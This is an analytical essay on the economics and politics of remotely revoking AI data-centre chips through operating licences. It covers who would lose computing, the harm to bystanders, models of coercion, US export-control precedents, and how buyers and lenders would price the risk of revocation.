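A country's share of world computing power matters when it is competing with others, for example to train the best model or sell the cheapest AI service. Many other uses need a certain number of chips, regardless of how many exist elsewhere. A police force that needs 1,000 chips to search its camera footage for faces can keep using those chips to do so after the world's total has tripled. The same is true of an army analysing satellite images or a bank screening payments for fraud.

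Revocation removes much more for such uses. If 9 percent of chips fail each year and the owner retires the fleet after five years, a new fleet would provide nearly four years' worth of its starting capacity. An immediate shutdown would remove all of that, compared with just under one year's worth when measured by share. A government that wants to stop surveillance or military work therefore has a much stronger case for revocation than one that wants to stay ahead in AI research. Revocation would still miss some military uses, because the Jetson computers in Russian drones and missiles are not data-centre chips and a weapon in flight does not need to renew a licence.

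Better software strengthens the case further, because it lets old chips do more. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Some of that fall presumably comes from newer chips and lower prices, which would not help a country under embargo. But if software alone halved the computing needed for a task each year, a fleet that lost 9 percent of its chips annually could still do about six times as much of that task after three years.

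The owner would not need to write the software, because anyone can download an open-weight model. The best of these were about four months behind the leading closed models in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Some leading Russian models already build on Chinese ones. The largest new models may not fit in an old chip's memory, and some will need drivers that the owner cannot easily get. Still, the chips that a country has left under an embargo can become more useful each year, even as their share of the world's total falls sharply.

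Revocation could also take chips away much faster than an embargo does. Under an embargo, a bank with 2,000 chips might lose three or four a week to failures and have years to move its work to other suppliers' chips. Revocation could give it days or weeks, and substitutes may be scarce. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, hopes to run its GigaChat model on Chinese chips, but it has to compete for them with ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, which are rushing to order Huawei's latest model, according to Reuters (2026). If revocation had shut down Sberbank's existing machines, the bank would have had none running while it waited for new chips.

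### Three kinds of buyer

How much revocation adds also depends on how a country gets its computing. The three countries in the table each use the equivalent of 100,000 H100s and come under sanctions that ban new sales and close accounts for rented computing.

| Buyer | Owned chips that need renewals | Owned chips that need none | Rented abroad | Lost soon without revocation | Extra loss from revocation |
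|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large recent purchase | 90,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 90,000 |
| Mostly old chips | 0 | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly rents abroad | 10,000 | 0 | 90,000 | 90,000 | 10,000 |

The country with a large recent purchase has by far the most to lose. Existing sanctions would leave it with all its chips and perhaps five years to use them. A country could also become this vulnerable quickly. If its computing power grows 2.6-fold in a year, as the world's did, chips bought that year make up about 62 percent of the total. After two years of such growth, chips bought in that time make up about 85 percent. A chipmaker that started building in operating licences could therefore give its government power over most of a fast-growing buyer's computing well before the older chips wore out.

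Revocation adds nothing to sanctions on a country with old chips unless an earlier firmware update gave them a licence check. Even then, a fleet with two years of working life left would lose less than half as much future capacity as a new one. Russia is roughly in this position.

The country that rents abroad could lose nine-tenths of its computing within days under ordinary sanctions. Revocation would matter only for the chips it kept at home, though these might run its most sensitive work. If it rented from providers in a country that did not join the sanctions, the US government might also consider refusing renewals to those providers. That would punish companies for serving a customer and reach well beyond the sanctioned country.

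Revocation could affect fewer chips than world sales suggest. Since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The remaining 18 percent or so has gone to all other countries, much of it presumably to ones that the US government has no plans to sanction.

### Hospitals, universities and foreign tenants

Revocation could stop machines that a hospital already uses to read scans, which an embargo on new chips would leave running. For example, a cloud company might rent 500 of its 10,000 chips to an army contractor, 1,000 to hospitals and universities, 2,500 to firms from neighbouring countries and 6,000 to local businesses. If the US government let all the company's licences expire, it would stop the contractor's 500 chips and the 9,500 that other customers use.

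Refusing only some renewals might be worse. If half the chips stopped, the company or its government would decide who got the rest, and the contractor would probably be among the first to get them. It could keep its full 500 chips' worth of computing while the hospitals and foreign firms lost theirs. Under an embargo, the company or government would also be tempted to favour the contractor as chips wore out, but the shortage would grow slowly enough for other tenants to leave. A foreign firm with customer records in the data centre could copy them elsewhere over several months, rather than trying to do it in a week while every other tenant did the same.

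It is also hard to tell which users are civilian. Moscow State University has a new AI faculty whose first 72 students were due to start in September 2026, with access to one of Russia's most powerful supercomputers. The university's AI institute, part of the same network, is headed by Vladimir Putin's daughter (Ostrovsky, 2026, *Russia Wants AI Sovereignty. It Has a Chip Problem*). An official in Washington might consider the supercomputer a legitimate target even though students would see it as a machine they need for their degrees.

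A country that has been under sanctions for years may still come to depend on foreign chips for public services. In October 2026 a Russian government working group proposed allowing foreign AI hardware in trusted systems for state bodies and critical infrastructure, because Russia had no equivalent, according to CNews' *Иностранные графические процессоры допустят к работе на критической инфраструктуре и госсистемах России* (2026). If those chips needed licences from abroad to keep running, a refusal aimed at the Russian state could also interrupt services that ordinary people use.

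## Whether a government would use the power

A government that could stop chips abroad would have to weigh the gain against the harm to bystanders, to its chipmakers' future sales and to its own reputation with buyers. No government has yet faced that choice with AI chips, because the chips in use need no operating licence. The best guides to how a government would choose are research on economic coercion and the US government's record with its existing controls.

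### A decision rule

A government acting in its own interest would revoke if

G > C + L

where G is the immediate gain, such as halting a weapons project, C is the direct cost, including lawsuits, retaliation and harm to hospitals, and L is today's value of the sales and influence it would lose later. Suppose revocation costs the government an amount ℓ in each of the next ten years. If δ is the weight it gives to a loss one year away, compared with the same loss today, then

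L = ℓ × (δ + δ² + … + δ¹⁰)

Suppose revoking chips would bring a government a gain worth $3 billion, at a direct cost of $0.5 billion and later losses of $0.4 billion a year. A patient government, with a discount factor of δ = 0.95, would value the later losses at $3.05 billion and would not revoke, because the total cost of $3.55 billion exceeds the gain. A government with δ = 0.8, perhaps because it faces an election, would value the same losses at $1.4 billion and revoke. The dollar figures stand in for security benefits that nobody can price exactly, so officials who want to revoke can usually argue that the gain, G, is higher.

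The later losses also depend on how far a revocation changes buyers' minds. They can be written as

L = K × (q − r)

where q is the chance of future revocation that buyers expect after seeing one, r is the chance they expect after seeing the government hold back, and K is what the government would lose if buyers went from certain safety to certain revocation. With K at $30 billion, q at 25 percent and r at 5 percent, L is $6 billion and the government in the example should hold back. But if buyers already assume that the switch will be used, they may treat restraint as a postponement. With r at 20 percent, L falls to $1.5 billion and revoking pays. Buyers' suspicion can therefore bring about the behaviour they fear.

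A government's decision not to revoke chips also reassures buyers only if they know about it. If the government sanctions a company but openly lets the company's chips keep running, buyers have some evidence of its restraint.

L is smallest after relations have broken down, because a country under a full embargo will not buy more American chips. The government then risks losing sales only to buyers elsewhere. If the aim is to limit a rival's share of world computing power, waiting also makes revocation less effective, because about 60 percent of what it could remove falls in the first year of an embargo. Both are reasons for a government to act early in a serious dispute.

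### Why a threat may achieve more

A government that wants a concession may do better to threaten revocation than to carry it out. The target would give way if

a < π × V

where a is the cost of the concession, V is what the target would lose if its chips stopped, and π is the chance it gives to the government following through. If a country's companies would lose $2 billion and the concession would cost $0.5 billion, the country should give way once it thinks the chance is above 25 percent. The government would then get what it wanted without stopping a hospital's machines.

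Operating licences would suit this kind of bargaining because the government could withhold renewals gradually. In the earlier example of 10,000 chips on staggered 90-day licences, refusing renewals for one week would stop about 780 chips. The government could then offer to renew them. A target that had doubted the threat would have reason to take it seriously, and most of its chips would still work.

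A threat does not help a government that wants to remove a capability and would accept no concession instead. If an army is using the chips to pick targets, a warning only gives it time to collect unused licences or move the work elsewhere. Threats can also fail, and a government that has threatened in public must then either act or look weak. Even a successful threat has a downside, because other buyers will hear of it.

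### What research on coercion predicts

In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which someone can exploit a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. The idea comes from the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), who argued that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, because each new user joins the hub that others already use, and that these hubs become hard to avoid. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

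They tested the idea on two cases, SWIFT and the internet. SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks, served some 11,000 institutions by 2016. The United States and its allies could obtain its data and exclude a country's banks, as they did with Iran's in 2012. The US government gathered vast amounts of information through the internet but did not cut other states off from it. It lacked the legal means to do so, and several administrations thought open networks served American interests better. A government that controls a hub will therefore use that control only if it has the institutions to do so and its leaders want to.

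AI chips fit Farrell and Newman's theory fairly well. Nvidia is a hub under US jurisdiction, and BIS and the Treasury have the necessary legal means. Location verification gives the government a limited panopticon. The government already has a chokepoint over new chips, and operating licences would extend it to chips after they are sold. However, Farrell and Newman use two case studies to check whether their argument is plausible, and they do not claim to predict when a state will act.

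They do predict that the more a state exploits its position, the more others will try to leave the network or build substitutes. In their view, the greatest danger to US power comes from allies, who are better able than its enemies to set up alternatives.

#### A model of coercion and escape

The economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, turn this cost into a formal model. It has one hegemon, meaning a country that can threaten to withhold an important input, and many other countries. Events happen in this order:

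1. Governments outside the hegemon decide whether to restrict the foreign input or subsidise a home alternative.
2. The hegemon tells each foreign firm to accept its demands or lose the input.
3. Firms accept or refuse, and then produce.

A firm accepts if

V − T ≥ V₀

where V is its profit with the input, T is the cost of the hegemon's demands and V₀ is its profit without the input. The most the hegemon can demand is V − V₀. If a firm would earn 100 with the input and 60 without it, the hegemon can take 40, and the firm is left with 60 either way.

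The firm's government anticipates this. It gains nothing from letting the firm depend on the foreign input, so it is better off making the home alternative more productive. In the basic model, the home alternative improves as more domestic firms use it, and every government therefore bans the hegemon's input altogether. The hegemon ends up with no power, and all the countries are worse off than if they had traded without coercion. Clayton and colleagues call this result stark, and in their general model governments tend to move away from the hegemon's input but don't necessarily abandon it.

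The hegemon can gain more by committing to take only a small fraction of V. If the limit were 10 percent, the firm in the example would keep 90, its government would let it use the input, and the hegemon would collect 10 instead of nothing. The model assumes that the hegemon can keep such a promise, and international organisations are one possible way to enforce it.

In the model, no firm refuses and is punished, because everyone knows exactly what everyone else would do. The threat alone is enough to drive countries away. Real revocations would more often result from misjudgement, or from a government's wish to remove a capability regardless of any concessions. The basic model also describes payment services, which become more useful as more people use them. This is somewhat true of Nvidia's chips because of CUDA, but the paper's estimates of US power concern finance, so applying them to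 chips takes some guesswork.

Its result about market share carries over more easily. Coercive power rises steeply as the hegemon approaches control of the whole supply. A standard formula for a buyer that can substitute between suppliers shows why. If the buyer spends a fraction w of its budget on the hegemon's product and then loses access, its costs rise by a factor of

(1 − w)^(−1/(ε − 1))

where ε measures how easily one supplier's product replaces another's. With ε = 3, losing a supplier with 95 percent of the budget raises costs about 4.5-fold. At 85 percent the rise is 2.6-fold, and at 50 percent only 1.4-fold. A modest second source would therefore protect a buyer a good deal, provided it had time to adjust. A US government that frightened buyers into moving even a tenth of their spending could lose much of its leverage.

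### Why a promise is hard to keep

If the government promised never to revoke a lawful owner's chips, buyers would believe the promise for small disputes but doubt it for large ones. In a quiet year, the most a revocation might achieve is worth perhaps $1 billion, and the prospect of losing future sales would be enough to deter the government. If a war broke out, the buyer's army used its chips against a US ally, and the gain from revocation rose to $50 billion, the same loss of sales would no longer be enough. Buyers can work this out in advance.

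A narrower promise, which gave up revocation in trade disputes but reserved it for wartime, might be more useful because the government might actually keep it. Even then, the government would need a way to bind its successors. Congress could forbid revocation by statute, but a later Congress could repeal the ban. A contract could promise damages, but sanctions orders can override contracts. Letting other countries hold some of the signing keys would be a firmer safeguard, unless they all joined the same sanctions. Buyers would have to trust the government to some extent under any of these arrangements, and only leaving the feature out of the chip would remove that need.

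Current US bills do not make even the weaker kind of promise. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page supporting the bill, says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the June 2026 text neither orders nor bans them. Huizenga's text also says that the Act does not direct the Commerce Secretary to limit any other enforcement authority.

### Three cases from the chip trade

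Since 2025 the US government has repeatedly restricted chip technology and then relented. Three episodes come closest to showing how it might handle the power to revoke chips after sale.

| | H20 chips | Chip-design software | Plants in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 April 2025 | 23 May 2025 | Announced 29 August 2025, effective 31 December |
| Trigger | Stated fear that the chips would go into Chinese supercomputers | Dispute over China's rare-earth exports | Stated wish to close a loophole for foreign chipmakers |
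| Role in bargaining | Officials later tied its reversal to trade talks | Direct: part of a trade for rare earths | No public demand, though trade talks with South Korea were under way |
| End | Promise of licences in mid-July, first licences in August | 2 July 2025 | Annual approvals replaced the standing ones |
| Duration | About 14 weeks to the promise | About 40 days | No break in supply |
| Goods already delivered | Kept working | Kept working, but customers lost support and updates | Kept working, with parts and upgrades now dependent on yearly approval |

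#### The H20

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed an export licence to sell the H20 in China, and a few days later that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock it could not sell and orders it could not cancel. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied against the restriction and met President Trump in July. Within days, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales, though Beijing then discouraged purchases.

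Officials had presented the requirement as a security measure. After the reversal, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as a negotiating chip, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked it to a deal on rare-earth magnets. It is unclear whether officials had planned the trade or found a use for a restriction they already had. The difference hardly matters to a foreign buyer, because either way officials bargained with a security rule.

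In December 2025, the government agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200 in return for 25 percent of the revenue, which it collects as a duty when the chips pass through the United States, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. A $300 million order would bring in about $75 million. This gives the government a direct financial reason to keep such buyers, which makes L slightly larger.

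#### Design software

Most of the software China uses to design chips, known as electronic design automation software, comes from the American companies Synopsys and Cadence and the US-based design software business of Germany's Siemens. In late May 2025 BIS told the three companies that they needed export licences to serve customers in China. The US and China had agreed a trade truce that month, but US officials accused China of holding back the rare earths it had promised. The US government restricted exports of ethane and aircraft-engine parts at about the same time. It lifted the software licence requirement on 2 July, after China agreed to speed up its rare-earth approvals.

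This case is the closest to revocation because it affected products that customers already had. Synopsys told its staff to halt sales and services in China. Siemens said in July that it had restored full access to its software and technology, which implies that some customers had lost some access. Installed programs could keep running until their licences expired.

Those licences were long, which limited the damage. If they lasted three years and expired at an even rate, only about 4 percent would have come up for renewal in 40 days. A dispute of the same length would have stopped 44 percent of a fleet of chips on staggered 90-day operating licences. A trade quarrel that most Chinese engineers could wait out would have become an emergency for their data centres. The government might have hesitated to do that much harm, or it might have got its rare earths sooner.

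#### The Korean and Taiwanese plants

Samsung, SK Hynix and Taiwan's TSMC run chip factories in China that depend on American equipment. Their "validated end-user" authorisations let them import it without applying for a licence for each shipment. On 29 August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw Samsung's and SK Hynix's authorisations at the end of the year, and TSMC learned that it would lose its own on the same date. BIS said it would grant the Korean companies licences to keep their existing plants running, but not to expand them or upgrade their technology.

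The companies and the South Korean government objected, and by the start of January all three companies had approvals for 2026. The US government arguably showed restraint, since no machines stopped, but it also tightened its control over companies from partner countries by replacing their open-ended permission with one that it must renew every year.

### How much restraint the record shows

None of the three measures disabled equipment that a buyer already had. This is only limited evidence of restraint, because the US government had no means of switching off an H20 or a machine in a Chinese factory. It did use controls that affected delivered products, such as those on software support, and companies complied within days. Outside the chip trade, a manufacturer remotely disabled farm machinery that Russian troops had taken from a Ukrainian dealer in 2022. The Pentagon has denied that F-35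 fighter jets sold to allies contain a kill switch.

Better evidence comes from cases where officials could have cut off support for equipment in use and chose to wait. After BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, it issued a temporary licence that let American suppliers keep supporting existing Huawei networks and phones. The licence was initially for 90 days, but BIS extended it repeatedly until August 2020. The main beneficiaries included rural American phone companies that used Huawei equipment, so the government was partly protecting its own citizens, whereas the owners of a foreign data centre would have less political support in Washington.

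Large foreign companies have won relief too. In April 2018 BIS banned American suppliers from dealing with ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that had broken a settlement over exports to Iran and North Korea. ZTE had to halt its main operations within a month. Trump then intervened, and BIS lifted the ban in July after ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion and place another $400 million in escrow. Also in April 2018, the Treasury sanctioned Rusal, a Russian aluminium producer. But aluminium prices jumped, and the Treasury postponed the deadline for ending business with Rusal several times before lifting the sanctions in January 2019.

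The ban on ZTE still had lasting effects. Farrell and Newman report that it appears to have prompted the Chinese government to reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers. Even after a reversal restores the goods, the buyer remembers losing them. In terms of the decision rule, a government therefore incurs much of L when it first acts and recovers little of it by relenting three months later.

Companies would resist a shutdown power before anyone used it. Nvidia argues that its chips should not have kill switches because these would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The June text of the Chip Security Act reflects some of the industry's concerns. It requires the Commerce Secretary to assess every year how foreign chips compare with American ones, and lets the Secretary waive the Act's requirements if they unduly burden US competitiveness. The waiver would be hard to get because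 the Secretary must also find that the requirements are inconsistent with national security and that other export powers have failed to deal with foreign competition, and must send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis 30 days in advance.

### What officials and sponsors have said

Supporters of chip security almost always talk about smuggling. When the House bill appeared in May 2025, Huizenga said safeguards were needed to keep advanced chips from "nefarious actors", according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the committee vote of March 2026 came a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China. Neither Huizenga's argument nor the Super Micro case, which gave the bill new urgency, concerned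 lawful owners.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said in August 2025 that officials were discussing software or physical changes to chips for "better location-tracking", according to the Taipei Times (2025). He did not mention disabling chips.

Foster's planned licence requirement for advanced GPUs goes further, but his stated worry is also smuggling. He fears China's military might be designing weapons on large arrays of chips, according to Wccftech's *The US Could Tackle NVIDIA AI Chip Smuggling To China*.

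Hendrycks and colleagues come closest to naming a wider target. They want to keep AI chips from "rogue actors", a term they use for terrorist groups and small pariah states. A small state can become a pariah after buying chips, but they discuss rogue actors' access to chips as a smuggling problem.

These statements are good evidence of what supporters want now, but not of what a later government would do. Officials rarely advertise a tool's coercive uses while they are still trying to persuade buyers and chipmakers to accept it. The stated purpose of a restriction can also change within a few months, as it did in the H20 episode.

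### How likely each use is

The estimates below are rough judgements of the chance of a shutdown within a year of each event. They assume that most chips already need operating licences and that the US government knows who holds them.

| Event | Full shutdown | Threat, delay or partial cut instead |
|---|---|---|
| The government identifies a batch of diverted chips | 90% | 5% |
| It sanctions a military supplier | 80% | 15% |
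| It sanctions a large bank or cloud company | 50% | 40% |
| A country realigns, without sanctions or war | 5% | 45% |
| A country goes to war with the US or a close ally | 90% | 5% |

**Diverted chips.** Revoking diverted chips is easy to justify because it enforces the terms of sale. The gain from a single batch may be modest, but the direct drawbacks are small and honest buyers have little reason to worry. The main risk is misidentifying a legitimate chip as diverted. The estimated likelihood of use would be much lower for an attempt to switch off every smuggled chip in China at once. Those chips may supply about a third of the country's AI computing power, and Beijing could respond by withholding rare earths again, so a US president might well leave them running during a trade truce.

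**Sanctioned owners.** A chipmaker would probably refuse renewal automatically to a company on a sanctions list, because renewing without an exemption would be illegal. The chips would then turn off unless officials intervened, whereas in most other cases officials would have to act to turn them off. Clayton and colleagues note that punishing one very small firm does not hurt the hegemon in their model, because the rest of the economy does not change. A minor supplier of drone parts is close to that case. For a much larger company, such as a bank with millions of customers, the experience with Rusal suggests that the Treasury would allow a long wind-down or negotiate. A full shutdown within a year seems about as likely as not for such companies.

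**Realigned countries.** If a country signs a defence pact with a US rival, its companies cannot cancel the pact, so refusing their renewals makes sense only as pressure on their government. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) compares threats against firms with threats against governments. Threatening firms one by one works well when each ignores how its own surrender affects the others. Threatening the government lets a dominant country combine its power over all the target country's firms and use it to change something that most of them do not control. The more the unwanted behaviour harms the dominant country, the more it favours threatening the government. The model is simplified and assumes that a government does nothing to protect its firms beforehand, but it suggests why realignment would give the US reason to threaten the whole country's chips.

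Carrying out that threat would hurt hospitals and universities that had done nothing wrong. It would also alarm every country that had ever disagreed with Washington, including the allies whose departure Farrell and Newman consider most dangerous to US power. Countries also tend to realign gradually. An election, a port deal and a joint exercise may each look too small to justify a shutdown, and the country may later return to its earlier position. War would remove most of these doubts, because a shutdown would bring a greater benefit and there would be no hope of future sales to that country anyway.

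Short of war, officials would probably prefer something like the treatment of the Korean plants. If they had doubts about a country, they could shorten its licences from 90 days to 30, ask for more information at each renewal and let a few expire. Most of its chips would keep working, but its government would have to consider every month whether they would still work the next month.

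## How buyers would price the risk of revocation

A company that thinks a foreign government might switch off its chips will pay less for them or look for others. The discount depends on how likely a shutdown is, when it might come, and how much the company has spent on things that are useless without working chips.

### The hold-up problem

Economists call this danger hold-up. It arises when someone makes an investment that is worth far less outside one particular relationship. Once they have spent the money, the other party can demand better terms, because the investor would lose much of the investment's value by walking away.

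Suppose a cloud company buys 10,000 chips at $25,000 each and spends another $150 million on the building, cooling and power supply, for a total of $400 million. This split is plausible because, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), the racks that hold the chips make up most of the capital cost of a modern AI data centre. The company expects the site to earn $480 million after running costs. Before it builds, it would give up at most the $80 million profit to secure the chips, because it could otherwise keep its money. Once the site is built, a shutdown would leave the company with something it could sell for perhaps $60 million, so it would give up as much as $420 million to keep the chips running, even though any concession above $80 million would leave it worse off than if it had never built.

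The US government might demand something other than money, such as that the company drop a Chinese customer, admit inspectors or lobby ministers in its own country. The chipmaker could exploit the same dependence by charging more for renewals, though a contract could fix that price and a court could hold a private company to it. The government is harder to bind, because a later sanctions order can override an earlier promise.

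A careful buyer expects all this before buying, so it may insist on a lower price even if nobody ever makes a demand.

### A formula for the price cut

The price cut that would exactly offset the risk is

cut = 1 − Σ(δᵗ × vₜ × Sₜ) / Σ(δᵗ × vₜ)

where t counts the years of use from zero, vₜ is the value of the chip's service in that year after running costs, Sₜ is the chance that nobody has revoked the chip by then, and δ is the weight the buyer gives to money one year later. The bottom sum is what the chip would be worth without the risk, and the top sum is what it is worth with it.

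In this example, a chip lasts five years, and its service loses 30 percent of its value each year. The buyer uses δ = 0.9. There is no risk of revocation in the first year, perhaps because the chip comes with a one-year licence, and the chance of revocation is the same in each later year.

| Year of use | Value of service, after discounting | Chance of no revocation at 2% a year | Chance of no revocation at 10% a year |
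|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.630 | 98% | 90% |
| 3 | 0.397 | 96% | 81% |
| 4 | 0.250 | 94% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.158 | 92% | 66% |
| Total value | 2.434 | 2.379 | 2.174 |

A buyer who faces a 2 percent yearly risk of revocation would want a price cut of about 2.3 percent, or $570 on a $25,000 chip. At a 10 percent yearly risk, the cut would be 10.7 percent, or about $2,700. The cuts are modest because the first year, which carries no risk of revocation, provides 41 percent of the chip's value.

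If a large cloud company saw a 4 percent chance of coming under US sanctions in any year, and a 50 percent chance that sanctions would lead to a shutdown of its chips, it would put its yearly risk of revocation at 2 percent. With the same 50 percent chance of a shutdown, the risk would reach 10 percent only if the yearly chance of sanctions were 20 percent. Few companies would estimate the chance of sanctions that high unless they were in a serious dispute with Washington.

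### Recent chip prices

The assumed 30 percent annual fall in rent is close to the average since late 2023. IntuitionLabs, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that an H100 rented for $6.62 an hour in late 2023 and $2.83 in February 2026, a fall of about 31 percent a year.

But rents had stopped falling well before the end of that period. *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026) reports that the SemiAnalysis index had already fallen about 57 percent by October 2025, which accounts for the whole decline to February. A year later, H100s still rented for $2.74 an hour, according to *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026). One-year contract prices even rose, from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour between October 2025 and March 2026, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis). Barkr, which tracks second-hand GPUs, found that resale prices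 for the same models rose 18 percent between July 2024 and March 2026.

If old chips keep their value, more of that value lies in the years when revocation is possible, so the buyer needs a larger discount.

| Yearly fall in value of service | Price cut at 2% yearly risk | Price cut at 10% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3% | 10.7% |
| 15% | 2.9% | 13.6% |
| None | 3.5% | 16.3% |

A longer working life has the same effect. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) notes that investors dispute the accounting of companies that spread the cost of their chips over five or six years. With flat rents and a six-year life, the cuts would be 4.3 and 19.4 percent.

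Assuming flat rents for that long would be risky, because the prices of early 2026 came from a severe shortage. *Banks Balk at $3.1 Billion Nvidia-Backed AI Chip Loan as Syndication Stalls* (Faisal, 2026) reports that rents on some long leases had fallen sharply by December. Buyers would be safer planning for a fall of 15 to 30 percent a year.

### What the formula leaves out

Building and power costs would often continue after the chips stopped, but the formula leaves out these later costs. Manoj Purush, a lawyer in Singapore, points out in AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026) that an operator whose contract with a major customer fails may still owe money for reserved power, construction and loan interest.

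Suppose a shutdown any time after the first year would leave the cloud company with $100 million of such costs. At a 2 percent yearly risk, the expected loss is worth about $6 million today, or 2.4 percent of the $250 million it paid for the chips. Including this loss doubles the price cut to about 4.7 percent. At a 10 percent yearly risk, the cut also doubles, to about 21.5 percent.

The company might recover some of this by letting the site to someone else. Feeley argues that when neoclouds fail, the value creditors can recover will be in sites with a working power supply. That would help less in a country under embargo, because no new tenant could bring in American chips.

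The sanctions that led to a shutdown would probably also make replacement computing scarce. If that scarcity doubled the value of the lost service, the basic cut would roughly double. The company also could not spread the risk across its fleet, as it can with breakdowns, because one decision could stop every chip.

### Lenders and insurers

Neoclouds often borrow to buy chips, and the chips serve as collateral that lenders can seize if the borrower stops paying. Lenders to the AI company xAI, for example, can take over its cluster of 200,000 GPUs near Memphis and rent it out until they have their money back, as McNulty (2026) explains in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*.

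Lenders already allow for chips losing value. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that CoreWeave, a large American neocloud, took out a loan in August 2026 that covers 70 percent of the cost of its GPUs and is repaid over about four and a half years. CoreWeave pays about 7 percent interest on a loan secured on a contract with Meta, and 9 to 15 percent on loans it guarantees itself. The customer contracts behind the August loan last only about three years on average, according to *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). The lenders are therefore relying on someone wanting the chips after the contracts end.

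Revoking chips that secure a loan would stop the borrower's income and make the collateral nearly worthless at the same time. A lender that seized the chips would need operating licences in its own name. It might get those licences by moving the chips to a friendly country, if the local authorities let the chips leave.

To offset the risk, a lender would have to raise its interest rate so that

1 + new rate = (1 + old rate) / (1 − h × f)

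where h is the yearly chance of revocation and f is the fraction of the debt it would then lose. A lender that charges 9 percent and would lose everything needs 11.2 percent at a 2 percent risk, and 21.1 percent at a 10 percent risk. If it could recover half the debt from the borrower's other assets, it would need 10.1 or 14.7 percent. This interest is not wholly an extra cost of revocation, because the lender has taken over part of a loss that would otherwise fall on the owner. The owner's larger worry is that lenders may refuse the risk at any rate.

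#### The loans of November 2026

The BIS rule of November 2026 gives some idea of how lenders react to US legal risk. Within a week, banks and funds had slowed or paused four loans worth $7.8 billion to data centres serving Chinese companies, according to *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026). One bank gave up on a $372 million loan and a fund withdrew from a $300 million one in Thailand, according to *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (CFi.CN, 2026). *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026) reports that Citigroup and JPMorgan added US chip export terms to a loan for the operator Bridge Data Centres.

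A $3.1 billion project by Zankore, an Indonesian neocloud, has been delayed even though all of Zankore's customers are in the United States. Lenders are considering what would happen if US officials delayed, denied or withdrew its export licences, AsiaOne reports. The export licensing rule is only one cause of the delay. Zankore has also not approved a financial model for the lenders, and Nvidia has not settled the terms of its support.

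Nvidia had offered to buy up to 100 megawatts of Zankore's unsold computing capacity for six years. This would protect lenders against weak demand but not against revocation. If revocation stopped the chips, there would be no capacity to buy, and sanctions might bar Nvidia from paying.

The loan's interest rate is 3.3 percentage points above SOFR, the benchmark for dollar loans. A 2 percent risk of losing everything would use up about two-thirds of that margin. So far, though, lenders have reportedly responded mostly with delays and new conditions, including proof of an export licence before a borrower can draw funds. They are still lending in the region. Asia-Pacific borrowers raised $36.9 billion for data centres in 2026 up to 2 December, 45 percent more than in 2025.

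These loans are weak evidence about revocation, because the lenders were mainly worried about whether chips would arrive and have never had to price the risk of a remote shutdown.

#### Political-risk insurance

Insurance doesn't give buyers a direct price for this risk either. Standard political-risk policies cover actions by the government of the country where the investment is, such as seizing a factory. Here the risk comes from the supplier's government, so a buyer would need a specially written policy. The insurer would also have to be legally able to pay, because policies commonly exclude payments that would break sanctions. If a whole country lost its licences, all the claims would arrive at once.

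Aircraft provide a partial precedent. Foreign leasing companies lost hundreds of planes in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and many of their insurers refused to pay. A London court ruled for the leasing companies in June 2025, more than three years later. A neocloud with monthly loan payments could go bankrupt long before such a ruling.

### How buyers could respond

A buyer's simplest response is to ask for a discount, but it may not get one while chips are scarce. At October's rent of $2.74 an hour, an H100 in constant use would bring in about $24,000 a year, nearly the price of the chip, before power, staff and building costs. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* similarly estimates that a data centre pays for itself in about a year at on-demand prices, though owners often earn less on longer contracts. A buyer that expected to recover its money during the safe first year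 could accept a 2 percent risk at full price, but one with thin margins could not.

A second supplier helps only if a different government controls its chips, which rules out Nvidia's main American rivals. A buyer should be willing to pay 2.3 percent more for an equally capable chip that is safe from revocation if the risk is 2 percent, and 12 percent more if the risk is 10 percent. Buggy software probably raises the cost of using Chinese chips by more than that for most buyers, so few would move all their computing. A bank might still move its fraud checks to chips that cost 30 percent more for the same work. If those checks were a tenth of its computing, its total computing bill would rise by 3 percent, and the checks would keep running if its other chips were shut down.

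A company that rents chips avoids sinking money into them, but their owner still bears the risk of revocation. A local cloud company would include that risk in its rents, and an American one could close the customer's account within days. Customers can also face hold-up. SemiAnalysis reports that AI companies increasingly commit to more than four years and pay over 20 percent in advance, and a customer might not recover that money if its cloud company lost its licences.

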